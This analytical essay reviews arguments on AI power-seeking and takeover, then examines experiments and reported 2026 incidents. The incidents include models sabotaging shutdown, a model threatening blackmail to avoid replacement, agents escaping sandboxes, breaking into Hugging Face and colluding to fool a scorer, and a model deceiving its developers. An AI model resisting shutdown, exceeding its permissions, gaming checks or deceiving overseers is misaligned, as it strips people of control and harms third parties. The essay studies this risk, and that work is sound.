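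Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good, and the other lets it choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. We give each of these four endings a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. The agent is patient, so only the ending matters to it. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four require the agent to stay on. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best for three quarters of reward functions, although nothing in the set-up makes the agent fear death.

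Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect in total, starting from *s*, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values the future, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. In the example, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The position from which the agent can choose a room has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence that this is also the share of reward functions that favour staying on.)

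The theorem does not require independent draws. It applies to any reward function and covers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four endings are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, the 10 goes to shutdown in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements and to one of the rooms in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that in worlds like this, avoiding shutdown is best under at least half of the arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli raised the figure to at least three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They added that in Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of endings, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die at once.

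### Where the three quarters comes from

This result depends on treating all arrangements of the rewards as equally likely. Other assumptions about how the agent's goals arise give very different answers for the same two buttons:

| How the rewards arise | Share of agents for which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| All four rewards are independent draws between 0 and 1 | 75% |
| The three rooms always share a single reward, because the agent sees no difference between them | 50% |
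| Shutdown's reward is a draw between 0 and 2, the others between 0 and 1 | 37.5% |
| Developers succeed in making shutdown best in nine systems out of ten, and the tenth gets random rewards | 7.5% |
| The agent gets reward only for finished work, and can do none after shutdown | 100% |

Half the time, shutdown's reward is above 1 and higher than all the others. The rest of the time, it is one of four rewards equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is best in a quarter of those cases. Shutdown is therefore best in 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8 of all cases, and staying on is best in the other 3/8, which is the 37.5%.

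The world and the agent's rationality are the same in every row, so the results differ only because of how the goals arise. The assumption about goals can also make the result worse, as in the last row, where every agent avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

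They also acknowledge that their agents are perfect optimisers in finite worlds, whereas real systems rarely find the best policy. Heylighen has a point when he argues that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome in the real world. But he goes too far in inferring that instrumental convergence cannot happen, because people can't evaluate every outcome either and still notice that money is useful.

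The theorem defines "power" as an agent's ability to reach its own goals. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else, which is the most important gap. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

### What follows from rationality alone

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, if we knew only that it was rational and that its desires were random. In a single decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so we couldn't predict its choice. This is a weaker objection to instrumental convergence than it first appears, because money and computers are useful mainly if there are later decisions in which to use them.

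Gallow finds that Sia does favour some kinds of choice in sequences of decisions, and that it tends to keep its own desires. Suppose that Sia, if left alone, will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, while an altered Sia would certainly take *a*. The possible endings are then: *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If the values the present Sia gives these endings are drawn independently from one distribution, the best ending keeps the old desires in two thirds of cases, so Sia usually refuses the change. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the wider principle in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, Häggström's paperclip machine could abandon its goal of making paperclips without being irrational.

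Gallow also finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance and, as with the three rooms, acts that allow more choices later. But he shows that preferring more choices can lead Sia to risk its survival. In one of his games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans involve playing at least once than taking the safe option immediately, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. The game is contrived, since staying alive usually brings more choices, but one such case is enough to refute a claim about rational agents in general. Gallow adds that removing humanity might reduce the number of choices Sia faces, because other people's decisions keep creating new choices for us.

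For some goals, acquiring power is a bad plan. If Sia's only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the milk. Acquiring power can make more sense for harder goals. Turner and colleagues recall an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet into computers.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that the tendencies he found at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

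In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper *What Power Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, and is more favourable to the expectation that AI will seek power. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first, since the extra option can't hurt and might help. If a position widens the range in every direction, as a large sum of money might, practically every such agent will choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually counts as more power too, because a living agent can choose to do nothing, with roughly the same effect as if it were dead, as well as having its other options.

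Most real choices involve tradeoffs, however, and then even which option an agent is likelier to choose can depend on its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth will prefer the first kind, which makes a good result certain instead of 5/6 likely. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second, which gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither kind of power is greater for every agent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

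He makes an exception for overwhelming power. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome would rarely have to give up one ability to gain another, so most agents would be tempted by a chance at such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to seek it. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting how AI will behave in a world like ours, where even the strongest can't hope for anything close to absolute power.

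So Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find a real tendency but think it too weak to predict much in ordinary circumstances. Tarsney's exception makes step 4 depend partly on step 6. If, as LeCun expects, AI advances gradually in many fields and no system can suddenly overpower everyone else, most systems would have little to gain from a bid for control. A system that could easily overpower everyone else would have a much stronger reason to try, even with the same goals.

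### How bad the goals would have to be

Developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random. When defenders of the takeover claim stop assuming random goals, they usually say instead that the goals will be misaligned, and Thorstad mainly objects to this step. Misalignment comes in degrees, and a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned without endangering anyone. The takeover claim requires a system that either cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment or cares so much about something else that it outweighs that concern.

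Thorstad thinks the known examples of misalignment fall well short of this. In one experiment, an agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. As evidence, he reports that when he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everybody tumours for research. This refusal is a reason to doubt that a capable machine would misunderstand its instructions, but it is weak evidence about what such a machine would do, because developers train chatbots to give answers like this.

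His objections to the theorem are stronger. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states a choice leads to, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number. Likewise, in the second row of the table, the agent no longer prefers to stay on once the three rooms are worth the same to it.

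Thorstad then questions whether rearranging rewards tells us anything about a real agent. He would help an old lady across the street and wouldn't rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would favour one of the crimes, because there are three crimes and only one kind act, but this doesn't mean he was ever likely to become a criminal. His upbringing and capacity to learn made some values much more likely than others. He expects training to do the same for a superintelligence, which could see with "far less than perfect" moral learning that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

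The example shows that the count alone proves nothing, but it is less convincing as reassurance, because it assumes that training gives AI systems values as reliably as childhood gives them to people, which the two sides dispute. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who share some of Thorstad's doubts, compare AI systems to states that seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Modest concern could be enough in AI systems too, but someone would have to show that they have it.

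Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the takeover claim, and that better ones would need substantive assumptions about how particular systems are built and trained. This is narrower than concluding that AI will not seek power.

### Do bad goals outnumber good ones?

Another argument for the missing assumption relies on counting possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training selects goals from that fraction, the argument goes, we should expect a goal that is incompatible with our survival. Carlsmith has discussed a similar argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. According to this argument,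 there are more possible schemers than honest systems, because almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that machine learning doesn't work. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers to most of the other sums. Someone who counted functions would therefore expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on the rest, but networks trained this way learn to add new numbers.

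Bad networks do exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Some of these were close neighbours of the network that ordinary training found, which was right on 98.5% of new examples. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data. Belrose and Pope attribute the mistake of assuming it does to the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, we could give anything a 50% chance by dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

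Some commenters on the essay tried to fix the count by weighting it. More settings of a network's internal numbers produce simple functions than complicated ones, so someone who counts settings instead of functions can correctly predict that networks will learn to add. This is a fair correction, but the conclusion then depends on the weighting, and nobody knows what weight training gives to different goals. Another commenter compared the problem to estimating the bias of a coin that has landed heads 600 times in 1,000. Nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong, but a careful person will still get close to 0.6.

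A better reply is based on what training rewards instead of on counting. A network that has only memorised its sums will fail when tested on new ones, so developers notice and fix it. A schemer would pass, because giving the right answers is the best way for it to get what it wants later. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of good goals than of good arithmetic. This alone gives no reason to think schemers will arise, but the way training works is a reason to expect some unwanted goals. When developers reward a system for finishing long tasks, they strengthen whatever behaviour led to the reward. If extra access, more computing time or avoiding interruption helps, and the human or automated graders don't penalise it, training will reward getting those things. The agent with the bucket on its head likewise did what its designers had rewarded, which was to see fewer dry tomatoes,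 rather than pursue a random goal from a vast space.

An experiment discussed in the same comments shows both the danger and a remedy. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when they moved it. Putting the coin elsewhere in only a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new data. You couldn't tell from a counting argument that so small a change would be enough. But to make this fix, the researchers had to know what the agent might confuse with the coin and be free to move the coin. Developers can't safely give a system a real chance to take over the world and then correct it if it does, so they have to rely on simulations, which a capable system may recognise.

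Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The counting argument's failure doesn't justify so low a figure, since a claim can be true even if a popular argument for it is bad. Their other reasons include that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it could escape. Yet an assistant that works alone for days also has to respond to subtle signs, and developers train it to do so. Belrose and Pope also argue that an AI's goals are only patterns in its behaviour, which we should predict from its training data. If so, they too should worry about training a system on long tasks in which grabbing resources helps it succeed.

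### The claim that is left

The usefulness claim holds for many ambitious goals, but not for simple ones such as fetching milk. The pursuit claim is plausible for systems trained to get results over long periods. The takeover claim remains unproven for intelligent agents in general, and the work of Gallow, Tarsney and Thorstad suggests that nobody will prove it without making assumptions about particular systems. A conditional version of it still holds: an AI system will probably try to take control if it pursues long-term outcomes, expects to do much better in charge than under human direction, has a good chance of succeeding, and cares too little about what would happen to people.

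The last two conditions need different evidence. Whether a system could win depends on its abilities and on everyone else's defences. To learn how much it cares about the people it would harm, researchers could give it a task that is easier to finish by taking access nobody has granted, and vary how much the access helps, how likely the system is to get caught, and how badly people would suffer. If it stops taking the access once the harm is large enough, even when doing so would be easy and very useful, it has the kind of scruple that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks. If its choice depends only on the odds of success, it lacks that scruple. Researchers could also train copies of one model differently, rewarding some only for finishing long tasks and penalising others for overstepping their permissions, and compare how often each group takes access it doesn't need.

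## Do experiments on current models confirm the concern, or are they over-interpreted?

Researchers have been testing AI systems in roughly this way since 2025, and in 2026 several systems took access that nobody had granted them, without any staged temptation. Such a case would strongly support the standard argument only if it showed that the system had a stable goal, which it pursued against instructions and kept pursuing when the wording or the obstacles changed. The goal should also not come from the prompt, the text that tells the system what to do. If a researcher writes "win at all costs" and the system cheats, the result may show only that it follows orders.

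We attribute a goal to something when we explain its behaviour by an outcome it is trying to bring about. A cat that scratches at the door and then tries the window probably wants to get out, but if it keeps scratching after somebody opens the door, it probably doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour, by beliefs and desires, the intentional stance. It becomes anthropomorphism when people credit an animal or a machine with human traits on too little evidence. People can easily make this mistake with language models, which learn from human writing and so can produce a convincing plea for their lives without having anything like a fear of death.

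### The shutdown experiments of 2025

Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave several models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's model o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. It sometimes did so even when Palisade had warned it about the notice and told it to comply.

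Two Google DeepMind researchers suspected a duller explanation than a will to live. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, point out that the user had asked for two incompatible things, since a model that let itself be shut down could not hand in its answers. (Nanda, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, can hardly be accused of dismissing the danger.) They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed the instructions step by step, and ran each version 1,000 times:

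| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the notice comes after the work is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative because a system that valued its own survival should resist hardest when it faces permanent replacement, and should still resist after finishing its work. Gemini did neither. The third and fourth sets of instructions also ended all resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

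The 7% looks worse than it was because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work first, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The third version also changed both the order of priorities and the explanation of how to comply, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Even 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be a lot for a system that millions of people use. Rajamanoharan and Nanda claim that this test is too noisy to detect a mild preference for survival. They do not claim that the models have no such preference, or that their wording would work elsewhere.

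Palisade then tested clearer instructions itself on thirteen models, and they worked much better on some than on others, according to the figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Without any instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left the rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's own test, Palisade's clarified wording also worked less well than theirs.

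Instructions explain most of the behaviour, but the same instruction can nearly eliminate resistance in one model and have little effect on another. Ambiguity alone is a poor explanation of Grok 4's 67% resistance rate, since the instruction had already specified which request took priority. Palisade concluded only that resistance can arise in some leading systems and be hard to remove, which does not require a survival drive.

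### Does it matter why the model resisted?

A commenter under the DeepMind post thought the explanation missed the point, because the transcripts showed instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on valuing survival for its own sake. The commenter argued that developers could forbid this particular behaviour but couldn't list every unwanted shortcut in a prompt, and that training on longer tasks would make models more likely to look for such shortcuts. Another reader compared the test to a maths quiz with a rule that you must let anyone who comes for your pen take it, a situation in which most people would not hide the pen.

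One of the researchers preferred to compare the setup to an escape room. The problems were trivially easy, and then a dramatic notice appeared, so the model might well treat the notice as the real puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge in 33% of those without an advance warning and 89% of those with one.

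The more important disagreement was about future systems. A defender of the DeepMind result argued that if a model takes its goal from the prompt, people can also write limits into the prompt in plain language and tell the model that the limits come first. This would make alignment much easier than many people feared. The critic replied that a system could be dangerous without a lasting goal of its own, because it could work out afresh in every session that power was useful. Both agree about what Gemini did, but they disagree about whether written limits will still hold when systems work for days on tasks that are hard to finish within those limits. A short test with easy sums cannot settle that question.

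### The lesson of the talking apes

The shutdown dispute is one example of a wider complaint. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They wrote as researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, and say they take catastrophic risk seriously and want better evidence about it.

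The ape language studies began well. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan. But the people who raised the animals were fond of them and wrote down the most impressive moments, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped his chimpanzee Nim would interpret for wild apes, recorded every session and reviewed the tapes. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs they expected, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field then collapsed.

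Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the research on scheming. Their first example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and got him to solve a test meant to keep out bots by falsely claiming to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

Missing controls are a more serious problem, because they affect even studies with plenty of data. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The model did so, and the researchers warned that models can hide their abilities. But the result could also be explained by models following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest running tests with the same structure but without the threatening content. For example, a model could be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another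 is better. If it wavers between the desserts as often as other models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering is evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions, not of a desire to survive.

Critics also object to describing models with words such as "pretending" and "willing". They argue that a language model can play many characters, and that an actor who is convincing as a gangster may be harmless at home. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, Claude read fictional emails revealing that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment shows that the model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in a real office.

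Conflicting orders can't explain the results of one variation, in which Anthropic removed the explicit goal and told the models that their replacement would share their aims. Most still resorted to blackmail, as a commenter under the DeepMind post noted. Role-play could still explain this, since people have written many stories about machines that resist being shut down. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

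Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections. They concede that models, unlike apes, are getting cleverer every few months, so waiting for perfect controls has a downside. But they argue that high stakes don't justify accepting weak evidence, because weak evidence will discredit the field. They also consider the objection that the mere ability to scheme is dangerous, and reply that this is a lesser danger because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That reply depends on models being compliant, and Grok 4's 72% is a reason to doubt that they are.

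The comparison also fails in another way. The ape researchers wanted to know whether signing was really language, so a mundane explanation undermined their result. People who study AI safety mostly want to know what a system will do, and a program that disables its off switch because it is playing a character has still disabled it. The explanation still matters because it helps researchers predict when the behaviour will recur. If role-play is the cause, the behaviour should disappear in a less story-like setting, but if training has rewarded it, it should also appear in ordinary work with no fictional scenario.

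### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, the behaviour appeared in a test that involved no fictional story. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws without the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got onto the internet, set up a message board, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used the board to help one another cheat, and 700 that joined the attack.

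The agents were very persistent. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most agents soon found the expected answer by cheating. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI found that this work gained them nothing, because its version of the scorer made no such check.

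The prompt asked the agents to break into a particular program, but not into another company. The goal therefore came largely from the task, while the agents chose the means. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued. One stopped because it should not harm real infrastructure, then resumed when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

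Training probably helped form the habit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training reinforced this. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This behavior is closer to instrumental convergence than anything in the shutdown tests.

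Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In that respect, the attack was not much like a plot against humanity. However, the investigators had transcripts from essentially one week, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked.

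Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* called the incident a major warning shot, perhaps the last. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI also called it a warning shot and paused parts of its work on new frontier models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes. He is partly right, since better engineering could have closed the flaws that let the agents out, but those flaws don't explain why the agents tried to leave.

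In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad, though Claude presumably had no opportunity to break into anything in most of them. A more informative rate comes from the test in which an agent invented a user to push malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute ran that test, a year after Summerfield and colleagues there had warned against relying on anecdotes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

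### Lower rates, and a cancelled release

Newer models do better on tests of this behaviour. Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where something outside the sandbox would help. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a lower tendency to escape.

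In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, Anthropic researchers O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found a much higher rate, with recent Claude models reaching outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. The two results are compatible if reaching outside and misusing what is there are counted separately, and O'Rahilly and Kaviani do say that recent models go on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. OpenAI likewise found, in a test it built after the July incident, that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

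Models do not automatically behave better as they become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The decision also shows that tests can stop a release, at least when a company is willing to act on them.

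### When the model suspects a test

All these rates come from tests, and models increasingly mention that they may be in one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's own testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering that possibility is not the same as believing it, and Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model's ability to tell test transcripts from real ones doesn't show that it knows anything about its own situation. But a safety test can still mislead if the model behaves differently when signs of a test are present.

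A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter:

measured rate = (share of runs with suspicion × rate when suspicious) + (share without suspicion × rate when not suspicious)

Suppose the 96% suspicion rate also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test. This is only an assumption, because the 96% comes from a different test. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved only when it suspected nothing, the measured 3.1% would all come from the other 4% of runs, and its rate in those runs would be about 78%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1%. If it misbehaved only when it took the test for a game, the rate in real use would be zero. If only half the runs aroused suspicion, the worst case would be 6.2%, so the measured rate is a much weaker guide to real use when nearly every run arouses suspicion.

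Alarming results are open to the same doubt, as Gemini's comments about puzzles show. But a model that mistakes reality for a game can do real damage, as Claude did when it broke into real systems after reading that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment as very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may suspect tests more often than the company believes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the British test because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested.

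Records of ordinary use help answer this question because the tasks are real. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, all aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing an independent goal. This is reassuring about typical behaviour, but less so about how a model would act given a rare opportunity to misbehave, because ordinary users seldom give a model unsupervised access to anything valuable.

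### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

Thorstad describes an argument that people often base on such findings: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so some future systems will too, and so some will resist even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks few sceptics will dispute the first two claims. He disputes the third, arguing that Palisade ran a single study of a single task, that the task involved no serious harm, that the resistance came mostly from one of thirteen models, and that clearer instructions could remove it.

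He wrote in June 2026, and events over the next few months weakened several of these points. The third was already a little generous, since three models resisted almost every time until someone told them not to. By the autumn, agents from two companies had harmed real organisations in several tests, and some OpenAI agents had continued after writing that they were probably exceeding their authority.

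The gap between his second and third claims remains. No experiment or incident has shown a system carrying on when it had good reason to think that people would die or lose control of their future. Some agents refused to attack Hugging Face, which is some evidence that training instils scruples. But the attack went ahead without them, and at least one other agent dropped its objection when a peer urged it on. None of these systems came close to holding power that people could not take back. OpenAI's staff stopped the runs after an alert led them to the activity.

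How much this evidence should change someone's mind depends on which part of the argument they doubted. Anyone who thought AI systems would never seek access without being asked has good reason to reconsider, because systems have done so repeatedly and training can encourage it. The evidence matters much less to someone who mainly doubts that such systems could overpower everyone else. A hundred cases of cheating on tests would greatly raise the probability of further cheating, but they would raise the probability of a takeover only to the extent that the same habits would survive better safeguards, extend to far greater harm, and succeed against people trying to stop them.

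## Is the concern premature, or a distraction from present harms?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known argument that fear of an AI takeover is premature. They expect AI to spread slowly and people to keep control of the things it needs, which would give people more chances to stop a misbehaving system. Other critics argue that talk of extinction is already doing harm by drawing attention away from what AI is doing to people today.

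### From the laboratory to the law firm

By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI will transform society, as electricity did, but only at the pace at which people and institutions change. Slides that Narayanan based on the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute divide the process into stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies turn the method into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
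3. Early users learn what the product is good for, and some begin to write simple apps.
4. Organisations, laws and habits adapt. Once anybody can make software, for example, programs may become extremely personal.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Passing the bar exam is weak evidence that a model can do legal work, because sitting exams is not part of a lawyer's job. Developers still have to build a product that can handle real cases, and lawyers have to learn when to trust it. Firms and courts then have to settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer,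 fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor's second idea is that capability is different from power. They say the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and they use capability and power instead. Capability is what a system can do, and power is what it can change in the world. An AI chemist might design a superb drug, but it would still need a laboratory, patients for a trial and a regulator's approval. A system can't acquire these by improving its own design, so they doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

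Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control with familiar engineering and institutional methods, such as audits and fail-safes, even if alignment remains unsolved. They say this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they therefore recommend that governments reduce uncertainty about AI and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

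Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that the economic part of their position doesn't depend on the safety part. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that most office jobs will vanish in two years, but a poor reason to feel safe from a system that takes access without permission. OpenAI's agents didn't need Hugging Face to adopt them before they broke in. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that human attackers can also do harm without any slow organisational change. Their case against a takeover must therefore rest mainly on the claim that control is easy, and the incidents of 2026 count against that claim more than against the claim that adoption is slow.

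### What they added in 2026

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but rejected their safety argument, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, his reason was that even AI's developers can't foresee what new models will be able to do. He thought this justified "extraordinary" rules, including limits on what companies may sell.

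They answer that such rules restrict companies that have not done the harm, often before anyone knows whether it will occur. The rules would also gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Enforcing the rules properly would mean licensing models and restricting downloads, and the restrictions would have to grow as the technology improved. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biology.

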